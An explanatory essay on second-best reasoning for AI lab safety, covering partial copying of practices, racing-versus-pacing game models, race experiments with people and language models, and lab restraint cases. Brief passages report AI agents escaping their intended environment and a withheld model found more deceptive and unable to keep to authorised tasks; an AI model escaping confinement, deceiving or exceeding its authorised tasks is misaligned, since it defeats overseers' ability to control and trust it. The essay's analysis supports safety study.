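Ng and Lipsey differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. Both would tax a factory's harmful smoke. Ng would start with a tax equal to the harm and adjust it for whatever else is known, while Lipsey, in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, would start from present conditions. Ng (2017), in *Theory of Third Best*, also denies wanting to refute the theory of the second best. For AI labs, the debate matters mainly when someone claims that nobody can know how a trait would interact with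 racing. Ng's argument then gives a reason to act like the ideal lab, but only if the best level of the trait is as likely to be above the ideal lab's level as below it.

### From markets to principles

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem bears on the principles behind policies and institutions. Political philosophers have mostly applied it to the policies and institutions themselves, and have assumed that it has no bearing on the principles. The variables in the proof don't have to be goods or prices, so the theorem could apply wherever people weigh competing criteria. Wiens suggests the choice between scientific theories as one example. Daoust (2024) considers the idea for rules about what to believe, but thinks it is still unclear how the mathematical model applies there.

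Wiens illustrates the argument with an imaginary society that has freedom f, equality e and security s, each between 0 and 1. Its overall value is f × e × s, subject to the constraint f + e²s² = 1, so more equality or security means less freedom. In the ideal society, f is about 0.67, and e and s can both be about 0.76. Wiens describes this ideal with two kinds of principle. Level principles state how much of each value there should be, and ratio principles state the right balance between two of them. If something blocks the ideal balance between freedom and security, the best remaining society also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even though Wiens says that nothing prevents it from keeping that balance.

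The example is flawed because its two conditions are the same. The ideal balance between freedom and security is f/s = 2se², and the one between freedom and equality is f/e = 2es², but both rearrange to f = 2e²s². If people can't satisfy one, they can't satisfy the other, so the example doesn't show that a principle they could still satisfy has stopped being worth satisfying. The general argument still holds, because it rests on the proof. The tariff example also avoids this flaw, since the government could abolish the tariff on Y but does better by keeping it at a moderate rate.

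The distinction between levels and ratios also matters for a racing lab, because the lab is stuck at a level. If a society can't reach the ideal level of equality, the rule for trading freedom against security stays the same, but the best amounts of each may change. Wiens thinks anyone would expect such adjustments.

In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz accepts the theorem but doubts that it is a reason to stop trying to get close to an ideal. The theorem concerns ratios between interacting quantities, and Schwarz thinks that things that are good in themselves probably don't interact. If so, the total value of a situation is a sum, V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ), with one term for each basic good.

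This is separability again, at a different level of description. Inspection and readiness to stop interact because together they prevent disasters that neither might prevent alone. A description that lists only the results, such as how many people live and how well, already includes the effects of this interaction, so the interaction doesn't appear separately.

Schwarz adds that separability isn't sufficient. Suppose the ideal amount of something is 7 and only amounts below 6 are possible. The best of these may be 2, not the amount nearest to 6. For example, if a bridge needs seven spans to cross a river and the builders have material for only five, they should probably build none. Schwarz therefore also requires that more of each basic good is always better than less. When both conditions hold, the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal.

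Both conditions are open to question. Many people think that pleasure is generally good but bad when someone takes it in another person's suffering. If they are right, basic goods interact. "Closest" is also ambiguous. A society that falls slightly short on health may be worse than one that falls far short on comfort, even though its total shortfall is smaller. Schwarz's conclusion is secure only if distance from the ideal is measured by the value lost, and on that measure the closest state is almost by definition the best one.

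The assumption that more is always better can justify a partial move toward an ideal even without separability. Wiens describes a patient who should take an ounce each of two medicines that boost each other's effects. The doctor says that, up to an ounce, more of either is better than less. A patient who can get only half an ounce of one should therefore take it, even though the medicines interact strongly. An interaction makes a partial move harmful only if it can turn a benefit into a harm.

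### A good act with its partner missing

Moral philosophers have a standard example of a benefit that turns into a cost in this way. Holly Smith introduced Professor Procrastinate in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of the case in an influential article of 1986. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. There are three possible outcomes:

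- If Procrastinate agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer.
- If she declines, the student asks someone else, receives mediocre comments and gets a second-rate offer.
- If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student gets no offer.

Procrastinate is perfectly able to write the review. But if she agreed to do it, she would freely choose not to. Should she agree?

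Possibilists think she should agree, because they hold that people ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to them over their whole lives. Here, that course is to agree and then write the review. Actualists think she should decline, because they compare what would actually happen if she agreed and if she declined.

Procrastinate would copy more of the ideal professor's conduct by agreeing than by declining, since the ideal professor agrees. But agreeing does harm because it stops the student from looking for another reviewer. A safety promise that a lab later breaks may do harm in the same way. Procrastinate's case involves two yes-or-no choices and no smooth trade-offs, so it isn't an instance of the Lipsey–Lancaster theorem. It does fit Goodin's weaker claim that the second best need not resemble the first best in any respect.

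If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice to agree, the student ends up with the worst outcome. The actualist's advice avoids this, but it seems to excuse her from a duty merely because she would neglect it.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, reduce this drawback by separating how to evaluate options from which options to compare, a view quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, a 2009 article on the website Philosophy, et cetera. If the question is whether Procrastinate should agree, the options are agreeing and declining, and she should decline. If the question is whether she should agree and write the review, that option is better than any other, so she should. An actualist can therefore still criticise her for not doing both, but must give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

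Likewise, even if a racing lab is right that some trait does harm while it races, perhaps it ought to both stop racing and adopt the trait. Second-best reasoning takes the racing as given and doesn't justify it. The dispute hardly matters for other people. A student who knows about Procrastinate's laziness has to treat it as a fact and should ask someone else, whichever theory is correct.

In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman also examine a third view, securitism. On this view, what a person should do depends on what she can ensure by what she intends now. Procrastinate should agree if she could settle today on a plan that she would carry out, and decline if no resolution she could make now would last until the deadline.

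In practice, nobody knows whether Procrastinate will write the review. If a first-rate offer is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0, agreeing has the higher expected value when the chance that she writes it is above 60%. She can raise that chance, for example by starting on the paper before she replies. She can also agree but warn the student that she often fails to deliver, so that the student lines up a second reviewer. Agreeing would then do little harm even if she didn't write the review.

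## What happens when organisations copy only some practices of a model

Professor Procrastinate does harm by copying one part of the ideal professor's conduct without the part that makes it useful. Companies run a similar risk when they copy a more successful rival, since they rarely copy all of its practices. Economists and management researchers have modelled partial copying and have measured its results in a few industries.

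### Practices that need each other

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Japanese manufacturers made much better products than American manufacturers and gave ordinary workers a far larger part in solving production problems. *The Human Resources Revolution* (Shaw, 2004) compares the American discovery of these methods to the arrival of a new technology. Many American plants then copied some of the methods. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1999) examines 41 Japanese and American steel production lines. The Japanese lines all combined problem-solving teams with career-long training, job rotation, job security and profit sharing, among other practices. Most of the American plants had one or two of these practices.

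*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) summarises an argument by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts for why adopting one or two practices might not be enough. Workers often know things about production that their managers don't, and a company can set up teams to collect their ideas. But workers will keep quiet about an improvement if they or their colleagues might lose their jobs because of it, so the teams work much better if the company also promises job security. Practices like these are *complementary*, meaning that doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other.

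The numbers in this example are invented:

| Output of a plant (invented numbers) | No job security | Job security |
|---|---|---|
| No problem-solving teams | 100 | 96 |
| Problem-solving teams | 97 | 110 |

The teams raise output by 14 with job security but lower it by 3 without it, because the meetings then take time and produce few ideas. Each mixed plant does worse than either consistent one. A manager who tries one change at a time will reject both and stay at an output of 100, which may partly explain why old practices last so long.

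Practices can be complementary without producing this dip. If the mixed plants made 103 and 102 instead of 97 and 96, teams would add 3 alone and 8 alongside job security. The practices would still be complementary, but adopting either one alone would be an improvement. Likewise, in the earlier two-trait formula for a racing lab, a minus sign on the interaction term makes the traits complementary but isn't enough to make closing one gap harmful. So evidence that a set of practices works best as a whole doesn't show that adopting half of them is worse than adopting none.

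### Copying in the NK model

Real companies make many more than two choices. To study larger sets, management researchers borrowed the NK model from evolutionary biology, where Stuart Kauffman developed it. A firm makes N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to outsource a particular activity. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the firm's performance is the average of these contributions. Each contribution depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. A computer draws a random contribution for every combination of these K + 1 choices, so a choice has 2 possible contributions when K is 0, 8 when K is 2 and 2,048 when K is 10.

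When K is 0, a firm can find the best combination by settling each choice separately. When K is high, it can get stuck on a local peak, where any single change makes it worse off even though a very different combination would be much better. With 12 choices and K at its maximum of 11, changing one choice replaces every contribution, so the values of the 4,096 possible combinations are unrelated. Each combination has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, and it has a 1 in 13 chance of beating them all, so there are about 315 local peaks, only one of which is the best combination.

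In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) used a model of this kind to ask whether complexity alone can protect a successful strategy from imitators. Rivkin gave the imitators a fixed, imperfect ability to copy, and found that their errors hurt their performance more as interactions increased. This happens because an imitator reproduces a contribution only by getting all K + 1 of the choices behind it right. An imitator who gets each choice right nine times in ten reproduces 90% of the leader's contributions when K is 0, 73% when K is 2, and 31% when K is 10.

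Rivkin's imitators try to copy the whole strategy and make mistakes. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, instead vary how much a firm copies. Their simulation has five firms with 12 practices each, and K is either 2 or 10. In each period, a firm tests changing each practice on its own and makes the best change. When no such change helps, it copies a set number of randomly chosen practices from the best-performing firm, then resumes changing one practice at a time. Csaszar and Siggelkow ran each version 1,000 times and compared average performance after 10 periods and after 100.

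If the same practices produce the same results in every firm, the best amount to copy depends on K and on how long the firm can wait:

| | Few interactions (K = 2) | Many interactions (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 periods | Copying more is better, with little gain beyond 8 practices | Copying 3 is worse than copying none, and copying 10 is best |
| After 100 periods | Copying about 5 is best, and copying more is slightly worse | Copying an intermediate number is best |

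Partial copying does harm when a firm with many interactions among its practices copies about three new ones and has little time to adjust. The new practices probably clash with the nine or so that it kept. A firm that copies only one or two can usually recover by reversing them, but after three or four it probably can't. A firm that copies ten also gets most of the practices that the new ones depend on.

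With enough time, however, a moderate amount of copying works best, because it dislodges the firm from its local peak and makes it search again. This can help even if the copied practices have no value of their own. Csaszar and Siggelkow speculate that this is why managers benefit from the business books sold in airports.

Copying works less well when the firms differ. In another version, only four of the 12 practices work the same way in every firm, and each firm knows which four and copies only from those. Copying nothing is then best for both values of K and both time horizons. If the firms don't know which practices they share and copy at random from all 12, copying one to three helps in the long run, again because it makes them search.

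There are two exceptions. When K is 0, copying does no harm and gets firms to the best combination sooner. Copying can also work between very different organisations if the practices form a module, a group of practices that interact mainly with each other. For instance, the US government's airline for transporting prisoners could probably copy how American Airlines maintains its engines.

These firms can change any practice, but a racing lab believes it can't change one of its traits. Adding this restriction turns the NK model into a second-best problem. Suppose a firm can't change one of its 12 practices, and that practice differs from the one in the best overall combination. When K is 0, the firm should still match that combination on the other 11. When K is 11, the best combination available to the firm matches the best overall combination on only five or six of those 11 on average, which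 is no better than chance. If the firm copies all 11, it can expect to do about as well as a firm that picked its practices at random.

The NK model probably exaggerates this danger for safety practices. It assigns contributions at random, so a practice is good or bad only in combination with others, whereas real safety practices usually serve some purpose in most settings. The model supports the claim that a partial copy can do harm when practices interact strongly, but someone still has to measure how strongly they interact in a given industry.

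### The steel finishing lines

The best-known field study, *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997), covers 36 American steel finishing lines at 17 companies. Each line unrolls coils of steel, treats the strip and rolls it up again, usually with seven or eight operators. All the lines do the same job with similar machines, so differences in output are easier to trace to management.

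For *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, Ichniowski and Shaw visited each line for one to three days and interviewed managers, workers and, where there was a union, its representatives. The researchers also collected 2,190 monthly records from the lines, mostly covering the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. They measured productivity by uptime, the share of its scheduled time that a line runs, which averaged 92%. Their analysis controlled for the line's age, equipment and maintenance, and for the quality of the incoming steel.

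The practices tended to come in clusters, so the researchers sorted the lines into four systems. The gains in this table are those that Shaw reports from the 1997 study:

| System | New practices | Lines in 1992 | Productivity compared with traditional lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None, or almost none | 6 | – |
| Communication | Meetings or information sharing, and usually teams with low participation | 15 | 1.4% higher |
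| High teamwork | Usually teams with high participation and regular training, plus some others | 11 | 3.2% higher |
| Full | All of these, plus careful hiring, incentive pay, flexible jobs and job security | 4 | 6.7% higher |

Ichniowski and Shaw used cost data from one line to estimate that moving from the traditional system to the full one was worth about $173,000 a month, or more than $20 million over ten years. Yet only four lines had the full system. Older lines mostly kept their traditional practices unless the plant was in danger of closing, and the change often came with new managers.

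In an earlier version of the study, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) concluded that adopting one new practice alone had no effect on productivity. This result, which people usually cite against partial copying, does not show harm, and the lines with incomplete sets of practices did better than the traditional ones. The steel study therefore suggests that the practices complement each other, but without the dip in the invented example.

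The evidence for the incomplete sets is also stronger than the evidence for the full system. Some lines adopted one of the two intermediate systems during the study, and their uptime rose by about 2.5 or 3.5 percentage points with the same workers and machines. No line switched to the full system in that time. Its estimated advantage comes from comparing the few lines that already had it with the rest, and those few may have been better in ways that nobody measured. Ichniowski and Shaw accept that such bias is possible in comparisons between lines, but they doubt that it explains the gains of lines that switched.

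### Later studies

*Opportunity Counts*, a follow-up by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, found a different result for single practices in minimills, which make steel products in smaller plants with electric furnaces. Group incentive pay raised productivity by itself. Adding problem-solving teams raised it further, especially on lines with more complex production. Together, the two practices produced an average of more than 3,000 extra tons of steel a year, worth over $1.4 million. According to Shaw, lines adopted teams only when they already had incentive pay, so the study provides little evidence of what teams would do without it.

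Broader surveys are less encouraging, even about large sets of practices. *Do "High Performance" Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?* (Cappelli and Neumark, 1999) used national data on American workplaces. In Shaw's summary, the practices raised labour costs per worker and benefited employees, but there was no clear evidence that they benefited the organisations. Most of the other surveys Shaw reviews found higher performance. Surveys cover many industries with very different technology, and they measure each practice more crudely than researchers can by visiting a steel mill, so a real effect could be hard to detect. It's also possible that steel finishing is unusually well suited to these practices.

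*The hidden costs of high performance work practices* (Frick, Goetzen and Simmons, 2013) followed 25 production units in a German steel plant from 1992 to 2001. It found that teamwork and performance pay together gave workers a reason to produce more steel at the expense of quality. A company that measured only uptime or quantity would have missed the harm to quality and counted this as a success.

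None of these studies found that adopting part of a good system was generally worse than adopting none of it. The clearest cases of harm come from simulations with strong, random interactions. In ordinary companies, a partial copy more often seems to bring a smaller gain than the whole, or no gain.

### From steel mills to AI labs

The same mechanism applies to AI labs if their safety practices depend on one another, as some probably do. Suppose a lab asks its engineers to report any fault they find in a new model, but still rewards them for releasing it on time. The engineers then have a reason to keep quiet, like workers who might lose their jobs if they share their ideas. If managers take the lack of reports as a sign that the model is safe, they may release it more confidently than they would have without a reporting system, in which case copying only the reporting practice does harm.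 The obvious remedy is to copy the practice along with whatever it depends on, which here means also changing how the lab rewards engineers when a release is delayed.

The measurements don't carry over to the risk of disaster at an AI lab, because they concern productivity, which firms can observe quickly. A steel company can see within months whether a line runs more or less than before. The simulated firms see their own performance at once, which is why those that copy only one or two practices can undo a mistake. An AI lab gets much less feedback on the chance of a disaster. If a new practice doubled that chance from 1% to 2% a year, the lab would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 90% otherwise. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence about whether the practice was a mistake.

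Labs can learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters. When OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in 2026, the company had evidence of a weakness before anything worse happened. But a count of near misses can be misleading, as tons of steel were in the German plant. A lab could record fewer incidents by discouraging reports, or by fixing only the kinds of fault that its monitoring catches.

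The simulated firms also copy a competitor that exists and performs well, so they know its combination of practices works, but the ideal lab is imaginary, and nobody has seen its traits work together. Finally, Csaszar and Siggelkow assume that copying has no effect on competition, whereas an AI lab that adopts a safety practice may change how fast its rivals move.

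## When one lab slows down or adds safeguards and others respond

A lab that slows down directly changes the risk it creates. It may also change the risk its rivals create, because they can keep their pace, speed up to take the lead, or slow down too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious lab adds 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster and its rival adds 4. If the cautious lab slows down and halves its share while the rival keeps its pace, the total falls from 6 to 5. If the rival was racing mainly to keep up and now eases off to 3, the total falls to 4. But customers, investors and researchers may move to the faster company. If that lets the rival speed up until it adds 5.5, the total rises to 6.5, which is higher than before the slowdown. A slowdown helps whenever the increase in the rival's risk is smaller than the risk the cautious lab removes, so a lab that expects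 its rivals to speed up hasn't shown that restraint would backfire.

### Racing and pacing in a two-firm model

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the frontier, which means developing capabilities no faster than safety work advances. Leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when companies that care only about profit would pace development this way without a government forcing them to.

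Their model has two firms. At every moment each firm chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, which is racing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Nothing can go wrong while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

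e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, though by less, since α is larger than β. The firms discount future profit at the rate r.

Take α = 0.5, β = 0.25, g = 0.6 and r = 0.3, and let the hazard be a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. The value of all future profit, as a multiple of the present rate of profit, is then

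- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.15 = 6.67
- racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.25. If both pace, the rate is only 0.15, but they avoid the hazard. Both are therefore better off pacing together when the hazard is above 0.1, the difference between the two growth rates.

That isn't enough to make them pace. With a hazard of 0.15, racing together is worth 5. If each firm had to choose once and stick to its choice forever, it would face these values:

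| Value to a firm at a hazard of 0.15 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 6.67 | 2.5 |
| Firm races | 10 | 5 |

In this model, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paced. A firm that paces alone gives up half its value without reducing the danger, because one racing firm is enough to keep the frontier above the threshold.

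Pacing becomes possible when firms can watch each other and respond. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever stops. A firm that starts racing then gets 5 and not 10, which is less than the 6.67 from pacing. The threat works only if a firm would really want to race against a racing rival. It would, as long as the hazard is at most (1 − g)α = 0.2, the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from 1 to 0.6. Above that, a firm in the lead gains by dropping back to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down. The two cutoffs, 0.1 and 0.2, separate three regions:

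| Hazard | Pacing together | Racing together | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm that has a small lead. If it slows down to let its rival catch up, and both then pace, the result is permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. This reduces the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, from 0.3448 to 0.3396. A leader that cared even slightly about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else might accept that loss.

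Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when r + λ is below α, as it is here at a hazard of 0.15, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Two companies that trust each other enough to pace might also trust each other enough to take turns, and the public would bear much of the risk.

### Safeguards that make racing safer

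One way a safeguard can affect this race is by raising the safety threshold faster, so that more capable models become safe to build. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and firms facing a hazard of 0.15 no longer race. Sharing safety findings could therefore make pacing more attractive as well as making models safer. The effect is limited when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. Racing then remains possible at some levels of risk, even if safety work moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

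A safeguard might instead make it less dangerous to be above the threshold, for example by containing a misbehaving model before it does much damage. This can make a disaster more likely. At a hazard of 0.25, the firms pace and no disaster happens. If better containment cuts the hazard to 0.08, racing is the only outcome left, and the chance of a disaster within ten units of time rises to 55%.

The safeguard does harm only if the firms were pacing themselves before it arrived. If they were already racing at a hazard of 0.08 and a safeguard halves it, the chance of a disaster over the same period drops from 55% to 33%. Since the leading labs are racing now, better containment probably reduces risk, unless they were close to slowing down out of fear and the safeguard reassured them. It might be hard to tell, because the same piece of research could both raise the threshold and reduce the danger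 of exceeding it.

### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen immediately what the other is doing, but real labs develop models internally for months before their rivals see them. Fudenberg and Koh add a *detection lag*, the time between a lab changing its conduct and its rivals learning of it. In this version, a firm deploys a new model L units of time after developing it. The model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

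A firm can now start racing in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.15, this is worth

B(L) = 10 − 5e^(−0.1L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 5, the same as an open race. As the lag grows, the value of cheating approaches 10, which is what a firm gets when its rival paces forever. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing, which is worth 6.67, once the lag L exceeds 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4.05. Pacing therefore lasts only if internal progress stays hidden for less time than that. With a lag of 4.05, the cheating firm gains a lead of 0.4 × 4.05 = 1.62 units of capability. The rival never closes this gap, so the cheating firm's profit stays 50% higher than if the race had been open from the start.

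The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. It is only 0.68 at a hazard of 0.11, but 13 at 0.19. Below 0.1 pacing fails however short the lag, and from 0.2 upwards it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal progress, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag. A lab that paces but hides its progress gives its rivals little reason to pace as well, so restraint is more valuable when combined with some openness, provided that rivals believe what they hear.

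None of these numbers is an estimate for real labs, and the model's assumptions matter a good deal:

- There are only two firms. A third that ignored the danger could keep the frontier above the threshold by itself, and the other two would have no reason to pace below a hazard of 0.2.
- Both firms know the hazard. If one of them thinks it is 0.05, that firm values racing at 10 and will race, and a rival that puts it at 0.15 then does best to race as well.
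- Safety work advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, a lab that slows down might move staff to safety research and raise g. It might also lower g, if alignment research needs more capable models to work on.
- The firms count only their own lost profit as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if they also cared about the harm to society.

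The first two assumptions probably make pacing look easier than it is, and the last makes it look harder. The model is most useful for explaining why the same slowdown can work against one rival but not another.

### How people play the race

Nobody can rerun the AI race to see how labs would have responded to a slowdown, but researchers have simulated races and paid people to play them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Unsafe development is s times as fast, but a player who always chooses it has a probability p of losing everything. In the simulations, players tend to copy whoever earns more.

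When the race is short and the final prize is large, the players earn more as a group if they are all safe, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. But they learn to be safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. A rule against unsafe development makes the players better off when p is between the two. Above 0.78 they don't need the rule, and below 0.33 it lowers their earnings. The calculation leaves out people outside the race, so it doesn't show that society should accept unsafe development when p is below 0.33.

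Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

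The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. People chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe get 59 units each. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe opponent takes on little risk and wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units even when the maximum risk is 90%.

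The clearest pattern in the later analysis was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe choice as after a safe one, depending on the statistical model. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which is the effect in the paper's title. When both players had just made safe choices, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the relationship seems to reverse, with players who were further ahead taking more risk.

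The rules also gave a player who was behind a special reason to be unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher payment each round at no risk. A lab that has fallen behind doesn't have this protection, since a disaster it causes can destroy it too.

The copying is more relevant to a lab considering restraint. It suggests that a rival who sees a safe move is more likely to make one too, which is what makes pacing work. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causes, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

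In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models, compared with 56% for people playing the original game.

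The effect of falling behind also varied. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the researchers told it to act as an executive with a strong taste for risk, it made unsafe choices more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Without such an instruction, GPT-5.4-nano made them almost equally often when leading (84%) and when last (87%).

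It isn't clear that the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game itself, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. The repeat is therefore weak evidence of how labs would behave, though it does count against any general law that whoever falls behind takes more risk. It would matter more directly if labs began to leave competitive decisions to their models.

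### When a weak standard lowers safety

In these races, one player's caution matters because others can see it and respond. It can also do harm by letting someone else be careless. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the model maker is careless when a weak standard applies only to the company that adapts its model.

In the paper's worked example, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Suppose they always split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Now the government sets a minimum for the finished product, which the adapter has to meet:

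| Minimum for the finished product | Model maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 1, with a minimum of 0.5 for the model maker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a minimum of 0.49, the model maker adds nothing and the adapter does only what the law requires. In the paper's version, the companies renegotiate their shares after the rule takes effect, and the product's safety is still 0.49. A minimum just above 0.375 does the most damage, reducing the product's safety by a quarter. Below 0.375 the rule changes nothing, because the model maker would lose more revenue from a less safe product than it would save.

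So the standard does harm only if it is slightly weaker than what the companies would have done anyway. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety even though it binds only the adapter. Minimums for both companies work better, doubling safety to 1 and raising each company's profit from 3/16 to 1/4. The companies can't reach this outcome through a simple promise, because the adapter moves last and would gain by adding less than it agreed to. A binding rule prevents this, so the companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

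The two companies are partners in a supply chain, so the result doesn't apply directly to rival labs, which don't share revenue. Rival labs still share the consequences of a disaster. If one lab becomes known for doing the whole field's safety research, others may decide they can do less of their own. The lab's work would still reduce total risk unless the others cut back by more than it added. The example suggests they are most likely to do that when the lab's work mainly replaces work they were already doing.

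### The doubt about a partial pause

Weak or patchy limits on AI development raise a similar worry. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause work on more capable general AI and on the algorithms and hardware for it. He was much less sure about a "partial pause", which he thought campaigns for a full pause might produce instead. Karnofsky, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

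A partial pause could go wrong in several ways. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. If a law depended on people's honesty, the most worried developers would drop out and leave the field to the least worried. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build up hardware. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than before, and the international race could be more intense.

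If a lab pauses for a year and then jumps to where it would have been anyway, it ends up no further above the safety threshold than if it had never paused, and the world has had a year of lower risk. The pause makes things worse only if the lab goes past that point, if the jump itself is dangerous because nobody has time to study the models in between, or if less careful developers have taken the lead.

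In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky also made two judgements, both with low confidence. He thought that an American law with broad public support that banned training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good, even if it was weakly enforced at first, had no foreign equivalent, and did not limit hardware or algorithms. He expected it to send other countries a strong signal about the danger. But he thought it would be bad to pause through executive orders that were patchily enforced, did not affect hardware or algorithms, and would probably be overturned by the next government.

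Both pauses are partial and leave out many of the same things. They differ mainly in how long they would last and how others would interpret them. That fits the two-firm model, in which a slowdown helps most when it changes what rivals expect. If everyone expects a pause to end soon, rivals have a reason to prepare for the next race.

### Three cases of restraint

Labs have held back models, or parts of them, several times. Each case offers some evidence about the downsides of restraint, but none clearly shows how rivals respond.

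Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company used the model for safety research and didn't release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Nobody knows whether releasing Claude earlier would have started the same rush several months sooner, so the fact that the race went ahead without it doesn't show that restraint is useless. The case is also a poor test of whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down too, because Anthropic explained its decision publicly only after ChatGPT's success, and rivals can't respond to a slowdown they don't know about. At most, the case shows that one lab's unannounced delay didn't stop another from releasing a similar product.

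OpenAI's decision in 2026 was more visible. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

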